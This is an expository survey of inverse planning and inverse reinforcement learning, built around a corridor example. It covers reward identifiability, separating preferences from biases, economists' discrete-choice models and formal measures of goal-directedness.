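The planner and inverse planner of *Inverse Decision Modeling* provide a general scheme for comparing these methods. The observer divides the planner's parameters, θ, into those they fix by assumption and those they want to infer. If F is the planner, G the inverse planner and ψ the problem setting, then

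F(ψ, θ_fixed, θ_inferred) = behaviour

G(behaviour, θ_fixed) = θ_inferred

| Method | What the observer fixes | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Constant-goal inverse planning | Perfect planning, β | One goal |
| Switching model | Perfect planning, β, switching probability | The goal at each step |
| SIPS | One constant goal, search method, distribution of budgets | The goal and the partial plans |
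| Alanqary and colleagues | The same, plus the rates of confusion and slips | The original goal, the current goal and the plans |
| Jacob and colleagues | Search method | Rewards and budgets |
| Kim and colleagues | One reward function for all depths | The rewards and the depth in each state |

The observer can also hold the rewards fixed and infer the agent's limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this to infer biases in drivers' attention. The method recovered the biases of simulated drivers in scenes from real roads, but the researchers had not yet used it to estimate biases from human driving.

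Running F on the output of G gives the closest behaviour to the agent's that the chosen family of models can produce, which Jarrett and colleagues call a projection. A closest behaviour always exists, even if the agent works quite differently from the models. Jarrett and colleagues therefore present the inferred parameters as an "as-if" description of the behaviour, not as an account of how the agent actually makes decisions.

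In the corridor example, an observer who assumes the agent plans perfectly but lets its goal change will conclude that it changed its mind, while one who assumes a fixed goal but allows limited planning will conclude that it forgot the key. To compare the two explanations, an observer has to allow both and make an assumption about how common changes of goal and planning mistakes are. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because an observer cannot, in general, separate preferences from biases using behaviour alone.

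### A dead end or a change of mind?

Suppose the observer considers two explanations for the ten steps. In the dead-end explanation, the agent has wanted the study room all along but forgot the key until it reached the door. In the changed-goal explanation, the agent was on its way to the library at position 10, changed its mind one step before reaching it and is now heading for the café.

Let the study room and the library be equally likely as first goals. One in five agents that want the study room forget the key. An agent going to the library switches to the café with probability 0.1 before each step after the first, and keeps its new goal. In both explanations the agent follows its current plan with probability 0.881 at each step, so these factors cancel. The remaining factors are

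dead end: 0.2

changed goal: 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.073

The dead-end explanation is therefore 2.74 times as probable as a change of goal, which gives it a probability of 0.733. The place where the agent turned supports this explanation, because an agent that has forgotten the key is bound to turn at the locked door, while one that changes its mind could turn at any step. If only one agent in twenty forgot the key, a change of goal would be more probable.

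After the first, the six steps to the left hardly help the observer decide which explanation is right, because both explanations predict all of them. The observer would learn nothing from another step left at position 5 or 4. The next useful observation comes at position 3, where the key hangs.

| What the agent does after reaching position 3 | Dead end | Changed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.733 | 0.267 |
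| Steps right | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Steps left | 0.271 | 0.729 |
| Steps left twice | 0.048 | 0.952 |

An observer could decide sooner if they were close enough to see whether the agent takes the key, or whether it tried the door handle at position 9.

A researcher who can arrange the corridor doesn't have to wait for a lucky observation. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* chooses an environment ξ by its expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the parameters θ after seeing the behaviour D:

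EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. At position 3, the observer's uncertainty about which of the two explanations is correct is 0.84 bits, and the next step reduces it by 0.38 bits on average. If the key hung at position 7, the agent would reach this point after two steps to the left instead of six.

The researchers applied the criterion to simulated agents that paid to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree, and tried to infer how far ahead the agents planned and how much they remembered. No single tree was best for every purpose, so a tree that is useful for inferring how far ahead an agent plans may be a poor choice for inferring something else about it.

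## What behaviour cannot reveal about the decision model

An observer can distinguish two explanations of an agent's behaviour only in an environment where they predict different behaviour. Some explanations make the same predictions in every environment, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. A decision model is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other model. Whether a model is identifiable depends on what the observer already knows. The easiest case is when the observer knows exactly how the agent plans and has to infer only its rewards.

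### Many rewards, one policy

Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. If the agent takes action π(s) in each state, a reward function R fits as long as

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a) for every state s and action a

where Q_R(s, a) is the value of taking action a once and following π afterwards. Zero reward everywhere always meets this condition, as Parr (2024) notes in *Learning From Observing Behavior*. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives the observer a single answer, but not a reason to think it is the true one.

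Many other reward functions fit too. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to generate them, potential shaping. The observer gives each state any number Φ(s), its "potential", and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel over a whole path, except at its two ends. If the potential is zero where the task finishes, they do not change which path is best.

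Suppose the agent in the corridor wants to reach the library and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Let the potential of each position be minus its distance from the library, so it is −5 at position 5 and 0 at position 10. A step right raises the potential by 1, which changes the reward for that step from −1 to 0. A step left lowers the potential by 1, which changes its reward from −1 to −2. The new rewards describe an agent that dislikes only steps to the left. At position 5, the values of stepping right and left were −5 and −7, and now they are 0 and −2. The difference is still 2, so with β = 1 the agent steps right with probability 0.881 in both cases.

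Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given policy in one known environment. They assumed an agent that follows the maximum-causal-entropy version of the Boltzmann rule, with a known β and a known discount factor below 1. The observer can choose any number v(s) for each state, and the rewards

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

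will produce the observed policy. The corridor has eleven positions and two actions, so there are 22 unknown rewards. Behaviour supplies only eleven independent probabilities, because the two at each position add up to 1. That leaves eleven numbers free, one for each position.

If the observer sets the value of every position to zero and β = 1, the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. If the agent steps right with probability 0.881, the reward is −0.127 for a step right and −2.127 for a step left. An agent with these rewards has no reason to look ahead, because every position has the same value.

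### When a second environment helps

Suppose the agent is a robot with two commands, "right" and "left". The observer can't tell whether it wants the library or prefers the "right" command, which would have a reward of 0, compared with −2 for "left". An engineer then swaps the wires to its wheels, so that each command moves it the other way, and the robot knows this. It will now give the "left" command with probability 0.881 if it wants the library, but the "right" command with the same probability if it prefers that command. In the second case, it will end up against the wall by the café.

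The two kinds of robot would still behave identically on a slippery floor, where commands sometimes fail and leave the robot where it is. Each position would take more attempts to cross, but a wrong command would also be less likely to move the robot away from the library. These effects cancel exactly, so for a robot that wants the library, a "left" command is worth 2 less than a "right" command however slippery the floor is.

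*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that an agent's behaviour in two environments does not determine its rewards if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same shaped rewards. In the slippery floor example, the potential has to rise by 1 per position on a dry floor and by 2 on a floor where half the commands fail, but the resulting rewards for the two commands are the same. Cao and colleagues prove that if only trivial potentials lead to the same shaped rewards, the agent's behaviour in both environments determines its rewards up to a constant. Observing the agent under two different known discount factors can also be enough.

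Different penalties can also produce the same behaviour when an action's result is random, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose commands succeed 90% of the time and the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each command. It would behave in the same way if it received no penalty for successful commands and a penalty of 10 for failed ones, because the average penalty is 1 in both cases. On a floor where half the commands failed, the second set of penalties would average 5 instead of 1, and the robot might prefer another route.

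Skalse and colleagues also point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits gives the same answer to the observer's question. Any of these functions can be used to predict the robot's behaviour in the original corridor, but not all of them can after the rewiring. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a robot trained by an imitation method failed completely. Another method had learned a reward function separately from a shaping term, and the robot used that reward to learn a new way to crawl.

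### Preferences or biases?

So far, the observer has known how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They represent an agent by a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's biases and skills. The observer knows the policy in every state and wants to work out both p and R.

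For any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into the observed policy. Take the agent that walked to the locked study room and then went back for the key. If the state includes whether it has tried the door and whether it has the key, its policy specifies one step in each state. At least five pairs fit:

| Planner | Rewards |
|---|---|
| Plans well, but forgets the key until it finds the door locked | Using the study room is good |
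| Follows this policy whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the step the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the step the agent takes in each state, 0 for any other |
| Reverses the sign of all rewards, then plans like the first planner | Using the study room is bad |

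Most people would choose the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the next three degenerate. To construct the pair whose planner always takes the highest immediate reward, the observer gives a reward of 1 only to the step the agent takes in each state. The planner then has to take the same step, so the pair reproduces the policy exactly. If this pair is correct, walking to the locked door was not a mistake. In the last pair, the agent wanted to avoid the study room and failed completely. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule these pairs out, because the observer can construct them from its behaviour there too.

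These explanations look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to eliminate them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity, K, of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, since running the planner on the rewards is enough. In the other direction, a few lines of code can turn the policy into a degenerate pair. Therefore

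K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are small in any ordinary programming language. A degenerate pair is then at most c₁ + c₂ longer than the simplest pair that fits. The pair with reversed signs is also about as simple as the sensible one, because it needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for humans the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits longer has a prior about a million times lower. The sensible pair is long because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational,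 and sometimes change their minds.

This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may be false for simple agents. The shortest description of the robot in the corridor could be that it wants the library and plans well. But a degenerate pair can be built from that description by rewarding whatever step a library-goer would take. This adds little length, so a preference for simplicity would favour the sensible explanation only slightly.

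Other measures of simplicity also fail to pick out the sensible pair. An observer would need to know which pair is sensible before designing a programming language that expresses it in a single character. Penalising slow programs doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores rewards can run as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the rewards to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs in the table, but it could still allow a pair that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

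An observer can still predict behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so there is nothing left to predict. A real observer has seen only part of the policy. A preference for simplicity can help them guess the rest, but it doesn't help them identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes that the agent would want help to avoid.

### Assumptions that can separate them

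Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. The observer can't infer these from behaviour alone. For example, an observer might assume that nobody walks to a locked door for its own sake. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

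Most methods of inverse planning make the strong assumption that the agent uses a particular planner. A weaker assumption is that the agent falls short of the best possible result by no more than a stated amount. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within its stated limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator visits enough new states and actions and its limit is low enough.

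The agent that forgot its key took 16 steps to reach the study room with the key, when 8 would have been enough. An observer who allows for 10 wasted steps keeps the study room as a possible goal, but one who allows for only 5 rules it out, even though it is the true goal. Under any limit, it remains possible that the agent finds everything equally rewarding, so the observer needs a further rule to exclude that explanation.

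Another approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is playing confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to have the better cards. The two reward functions are opposites. If Alice's algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half, she wants Bob to win. But the observer must also know that the quantity inside the algorithm represents her chance of winning, which is especially hard to establish for a human brain.

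### What economists assume

Economists met these problems in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who repeatedly choose among a few options with lasting effects. A classic example is John Rust's 1987 model of Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. An engine costs more to run as its mileage rises, while a replacement is expensive but resets the mileage to zero. The problem is therefore an MDP whose state is the mileage since the last replacement.

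Zurcher did not always replace engines at the same mileage. Rust assumed that he had reasons that were missing from the data, such as a strange noise from the engine. The payoff for each action is then

r(s, a) + ε(a)

where Zurcher knows ε(a) but the economist doesn't. If these hidden terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, his choices follow the Boltzmann formula. A larger spread in the hidden terms corresponds to a lower β. Rawat and Rust show that this model is mathematically equivalent to maximum-causal-entropy IRL. Choice frequencies therefore can't reveal whether an agent that steps left 12% of the time is acting at random or has reasons the observer can't see. Someone who corrected those steps might help in the first case and do harm in the second.

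In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar showed that to recover the payoffs in such a model, an economist must assume the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden terms, and the payoffs of one reference action.

The discount factor matters because behaviour shows only the sum of present and future advantages. Suppose a manager replaces engines of a certain mileage with probability 0.881. With β = 1, replacement must be worth 2 more than keeping the engine:

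2 = [r(replace) − r(keep)] + γ × (gain in future value)

A manager who ignores the future must get the whole gain of 2 this month, perhaps because the old engine keeps breaking down. One who plans ahead might lose 3 this month and expect to save 5 later. If the company decided to scrap the bus next month, the first manager would still replace the engine with probability 0.881, but the probability for the second would be 0.047.

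The distribution of the hidden terms determines the gap in value that each probability implies. If the terms were normally distributed, a probability of 0.881 would imply a different gap.

An observer can determine the payoffs that behaviour leaves open by assuming a value for one option, called the reference payoff. In the corridor, the agent's choices between the café and the library revealed only that the library was worth 2 more. Suppose the agent could also stay where it was, and was indifferent between staying and walking ten steps to the library. An observer who assumed that staying was worth 0 would infer that the library was worth 10. If staying was really worth 3, the library would be worth 13. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong reference payoffs can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict behaviour under new conditions.

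Some situations offer a plausible reference. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied people who read fiction in instalments and assumed that a reader who gives up a story gets nothing further from it. When the rewards are clear, researchers can try to infer beliefs from behaviour. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so researchers have used their serves to infer what they believe about their chances with each direction of serve. Most economic models instead assume that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct.

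According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to a change such as a new tax, while IRL researchers mainly want to train machines to perform a task. Economists therefore have more reason to worry about which reward function is true. Their assumptions sometimes work well, as when a model that Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated from the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Other researchers have shown that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

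### One level or two?

The behaviour of a goal-choosing agent is also ambiguous because an observer can describe it either with two levels, a selection rule and a policy for each goal, or with a single reward function over an enlarged state that includes memory.

The second description is sometimes just as natural. The agent with the stack of goals set out for the library, turned back at position 7 for a friend in the café, and then went to the library. The observer could say that its one goal throughout was to be in the library with no unanswered messages. If each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent achieves this, the best route from position 7 is to the café and then the library, which takes 17 steps. This produces the same 19-step path as the stack.

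A similar rewriting works for any agent. Take the agent whose goal switches between the library and the café with probability 0.1 before each step after the first. An observer can calculate the probability of its next step from the path so far, h. If the state is the whole path so far, the formula of Cao and colleagues with v = 0 and β = 1 gives the rewards

R(h, a) = log P(a | h)

| Steps so far | Probability that the next step is right | Reward for right | Reward for left |
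|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| right | 0.732 | −0.312 | −1.317 |
| right, right | 0.785 | −0.242 | −1.537 |
| right, right, left | 0.491 | −0.711 | −0.675 |
| right, right, left, left | 0.265 | −1.328 | −0.308 |

A Boltzmann-rational agent with these rewards takes each step with the same probability as the switching agent. For example, the path "right, right, left, left" has probability 0.5 × 0.732 × 0.215 × 0.509, or 0.040, for both. Yet the Boltzmann-rational agent has a single fixed reward function, and neither the café nor the library is its goal. No number of paths through this corridor could show which kind of agent produced them. Similarly, a hidden-intention model's good fit to mouse behaviour can't establish that the animal has a separate process for selecting goals.

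*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) contains a similar rewriting for a dieter who chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. A fast, automatic system values the doughnut at 1 and the smoothie at 0. A slow, deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. The slow system makes the choice, but an option loses ψ for each unit by which it falls short of the fast system's preferred option. The doughnut is therefore worth −1 overall and the smoothie 1 − ψ. If ψ = 5, the smoothie is worth −4 and the dieter eats the doughnut, exactly as someone with a single system would if the rewards were −1 for the doughnut and −4 for the smoothie.

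The two descriptions lead to different advice. If the slow system's values are the dieter's true ones, taking the doughnut away helps, because the dieter then gets the smoothie's value of 1 with nothing to resist. If the dieter has a single system, taking the doughnut away makes them worse off, with a value of −4 instead of −1.

Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point about manipulation. They add a yes/no variable to the state that records whether something, such as manipulative propaganda, has overridden a person's behaviour. If the person acts differently afterwards, two explanations fit. The person's preferences may depend on this variable, or they may be the same as before and the propaganda now stops the person from acting on them.

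There are still good reasons to use two levels. To cover ten steps of the switching agent's behaviour, the one-level description needs rewards for each of the 1,023 paths the agent could have taken so far. The two-level description needs only β, the switching probability and the two goals. It also predicts what the agent will do next if the café and the library swap ends, whereas the path rewards have to be worked out again. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) note in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that any policy is optimal under some cost function, but that this need not explain the behaviour. These are reasons to expect better predictions from two levels, but they don't prove that the agent has two separate processes. Pushing an agent off course can show that it remembers its earlier choice, but a one-level agent with enough memory would respond in the same way.

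### When the selection rule drifts

The selection rule may change over weeks or years. As with other changes in behaviour, an observer who allowed any rule could explain the change with a fixed rule, in this case one that depends on the date.

Cao and colleagues show that an observer can learn more about an agent's rewards by assuming that they stay the same over time. If rewards can differ at every step, the observer can freely choose one number for every position at every time and still fit the behaviour. For 20 steps in the corridor, that makes 220 numbers. If the rewards stay the same and the agent has a known deadline with a known final reward, its behaviour will change as the deadline approaches. These changes can determine the rewards up to an added constant, provided that the agent can reach every state and that different actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits.

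Suppose an agent that starts at position 4 goes to the library on half its mornings in March but only 12% in April. The library's value to the agent may have fallen by 2, or the café's may have risen by 2. The agent may also have followed a fixed rule throughout and learned that the library is often closed. To distinguish learning from drift in the agent's values, the observer needs a record of what the agent found on each trip. If the agent follows a fixed learning rule in which old experiences fade, a run of mornings with the library open should restore the March pattern. If it doesn't, drift becomes more likely.

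Combining too much data can hide gradual changes in an agent's decision rule. If the probability of choosing the library falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over 100 mornings, the agent will go there about 50 times, as it would if it tossed a coin each morning. The order of its choices reveals the difference, with about 35 visits in the first half and 15 in the second. A coin would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. But a rule that changed substantially every morning would look like noise, so the observer has to assume a limit on how fast the rule can change, as dynamic IRL does for the rewards of mice.

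### Choosing what to observe

Watching the agent from several starting points helps an observer distinguish rules that lead to the same choice at position 5, such as weighing reward against distance and considering reward alone. It also lets the observer see the agent in states it would otherwise never visit, which matters because its behaviour elsewhere may reveal nothing about the rewards in those states.

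A change in the environment can test the rule as well as its parameters. Suppose the agent has to carry a heavy bag, which raises the cost of each step from 1 to c. It is indifferent between the two places at the position s where

R(library) − R(café) = c(10 − 2s)

With c = 1, the agent was indifferent at position 4, so the difference in rewards is 2. With c = 2, the same difference puts the point of indifference at 4.5, and the agent should choose the library from position 4 12% of the time instead of half the time. If it still did so half the time, the observer would have to give up the rule, the assumption that the rewards stayed constant, or the assumption that the bag doubles the cost.

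Interruptions provide more evidence about how an agent chooses its goals. An undisturbed trip may contain only one choice of goal, at the start. If the observer closes the library while the agent is on its way, the agent has to choose again, at a place and time that the observer controls. By closing it at different points on different trips, the observer can learn how the next choice depends on the agent's position. The interruption itself may prompt the agent to reconsider, so it helps to include trips on which the agent is interrupted but can still reach the library.

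### Testing the method on known agents

Researchers can check a method on simulated agents before they apply it to real ones. In a parameter recovery test, they simulate an agent with known parameters, fit the model to its behaviour and compare the estimates with the true values. In a model recovery test, they simulate agents from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to each dataset, and count how often they would select the true model. Ostwald and colleagues used both tests on models of people who judged the contrast of images or learned which of two options paid more.

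Fitting the switching model to a single four-step path led to the conclusion that the agent never missteps, but an agent that missteps 12% of the time and switches goals one time in ten can easily produce the same path. A parameter recovery test would expose this problem.

An observer can calculate in advance the result of a model recovery test for the two selection rules in the corridor. The table shows how often the better-fitting rule would be the true one, with ties broken at random.

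| Choices observed | Agent that considers only reward | Agent that weighs reward against distance |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from position 5 | 50% | 50% |
| One from position 2 | 88% | 98% |
| Three from position 2 | 96% | 99.9% |

One choice from position 2 is worth more than a thousand from position 5.

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* reports a recovery test with two kinds of simulated dieter on a grid containing a doughnut and a smoothie. A "naive" dieter's fast system assumes that future actions will follow its own preferences, while a "sophisticated" dieter's fast system anticipates what the dieter will actually do. The researchers simulated 50 paths from every possible starting square and gave each model the true discount factors.

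| Simulated dieter | One-system model | Naive two-system model | Sophisticated two-system model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Wrong preferences | Correct | Correct order of preferences |
| Sophisticated | Wrong preferences | Wrong preferences | Correct |

The one-system model implied that both dieters liked doughnuts, because they ate the doughnut when they started near it. Under the correct models, only the fast system liked them. More data from the same grid would not have corrected this error, which came from the one-system model's assumption about how the dieter chooses.

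Success in such a test shows that a method can tell its candidate models apart, but a real agent may follow none of them. The test also cannot separate models that always produce the same behaviour. For example, simulated agents built from the five explanations of the trip to the locked study room would all take the same 16 steps.

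## Whether goals belong to the agent or to the observer's description

If a goal is something inside the agent, at most one of the five explanations of the trip to the locked study room can be true. But if a goal is part of an observer's description, several explanations may be equally correct, and the observer can choose the most useful one.

### Causing behaviour and predicting it

Rajcic and Søgaard contrast two philosophical traditions. In the first, a person's reasons are internal states that cause their actions. For example, an agent walks to the library because its goal, an internal state, makes it walk there. The second comes from Dennett, who asked when it is useful to describe something as having goals.

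Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting a system. An observer predicting a chess computer's move from the physical stance would trace the currents in its circuits. From the design stance, the observer would assume that the program works as intended and follow its steps. From the intentional stance, the observer would ask which move gives the computer the best chance of winning. In Dennett's recipe for the intentional stance, quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett says that one can settle whether something is an "intentional system" on practical grounds, without asking whether it really has beliefs.

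Other positions lie in between. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's view that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, goals belong to the agent as patterns in what it would do, not as separate parts that cause its behaviour. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is a good reason to think it is one.

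### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" has a goal and acts to achieve it. The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

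Each likelihood is an average over many possible agents or devices, weighted by their priors. A falling stone counts as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights, even though the network could play well without searching ahead.

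Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a grid with four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move from their previous move and what was in front of them. The agents headed for one balloon but occasionally took a wrong step. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower score means a better explanation. A difference of 7 means the path is about 1,100 times as probable under one explanation as under the other.

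| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The probability of "device" given the random path is 0.92, but this means little because picking each of the four moves with equal probability would score 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

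In another test, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a second. Agents with a constant goal scored 92.1 and devices 64.5 (lower is better), so the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. The researchers then changed the agent model so that the goal could switch with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The agents' score fell to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The odds changed only because the observer made a different assumption about what an agent might do, since the path was the same both times.

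Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's knowledge. It also depends on the choice of prior. If the prior depends only on the length of the shortest program, an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed amount to the program's length, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could build degenerate explanations with little added complexity. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which increases the penalty for describing a planner as a device.

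### Finding every consistent interpretation

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace the contest between predictions with a test of consistency. They assume that the observer knows how the system's internal state m changes. The observer proposes a POMDP, with its hidden states and rewards, and a map ψ that assigns a belief to every internal state. The interpretation is consistent if two conditions hold:

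ψ(new state) = Bayesian update of ψ(old state) after the latest action and input

output in state m = best action in the POMDP for the belief ψ(m)

Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Under their interpretation, the number is the machine's belief that a hidden variable has the value 1. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its rule changes the number to 0.648. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the proposed POMDP: 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.220) = 0.648. The action is also the best one for that belief, so the machine passes this check.

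A machine can pass the test with false beliefs, because the proposed POMDP need not resemble the machine's real surroundings. But the machine must update those beliefs by exact Bayesian inference and choose perfectly, so the test excludes any agent that reasons approximately.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, assume instead that the observer knows how the system would respond to every series of inputs, but not what is inside it. They attribute a "teleo-environment" to the system, which combines the world the system supposedly believes it is in with a signal that marks success. An attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that world. Different combinations of belief and goal can fit the same behaviour, so an agent that walks right along the corridor may want the library,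 or may want the café and believe that the café is at position 10.

The beliefs attributed to the system are then updated by Bayes' rule, but with the added assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". Suppose the system's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y, which looks the same. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since only one success counts, the system should choose B, as though it were certain that it was in Y.

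They prove that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment. Any such system, even a ball rolling down the corridor, can be described as believing that it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

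The theorem shows that optimality for some goal can't be what makes something an agent. It is less of a problem for Orseau and colleagues, who give longer goals lower priors. Their grid agents could have only four goals, and a goal that listed every move of a ball would be long. Their method therefore relies heavily on the prior to separate agents from devices. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify which of the permissible attributions are natural or useful, and suspect that an answer will have to account for limits on reasoning.

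The observer also decides what counts as part of the agent. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) imagines a demon that opens a door between two chambers so that gas molecules can pass only to the left. To an observer who considers only the gas, it seems to gather on the left as if that were its goal, but an observer who counts the demon's memory as part of the system finds no such tendency.

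### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict a system, compared with guessing at random. In an MDP, their measure of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σₜ ( log π_β(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/n) ) ]

where n is the number of actions available and π_β is the Boltzmann-rational policy for U, the most random policy that achieves a given level of utility. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The observer tries every β, because a clumsy agent may still be pursuing the goal.

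In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which runs towards it 80% of the time. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best β makes the Boltzmann policy run towards the cheese 80% of the time too:

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = log 2

average log probability of the mouse's choices = 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

score = −0.50 − log ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

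A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. Doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69 because β can be negative, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score.

They also computed scores for optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff. The score for reaching the target area fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the area grew from one square to three, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. It then rose slightly to 18.9 for four squares. When the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area and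 so seemed to want only those squares.

The measure can miss goal-directedness when an agent chooses among goals. Suppose the agent in the corridor starts at position 5, picks the library or the café with equal probability, and steps towards its choice with probability 0.881. Over many trips, its first step is to the right half the time, so that step scores 0 for each place. If the observer knows the current goal and defines the utility as getting closer to it, the first step scores 0.33. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness shows up fully only if the instruction is among the variables.

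### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard use several examples to question such scores. In the first, they remove the cheese from the maze. Every strategy is now equally good at obtaining cheese, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing the goal. This would make the definition too permissive, because every agent would count as directed towards everything beyond its control.

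MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. If every policy yields the same utility, the uniform policy is the most random one that achieves it, so the prediction is no better than chance and the score is log(1/n) − log(1/n) = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in this maze, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed.

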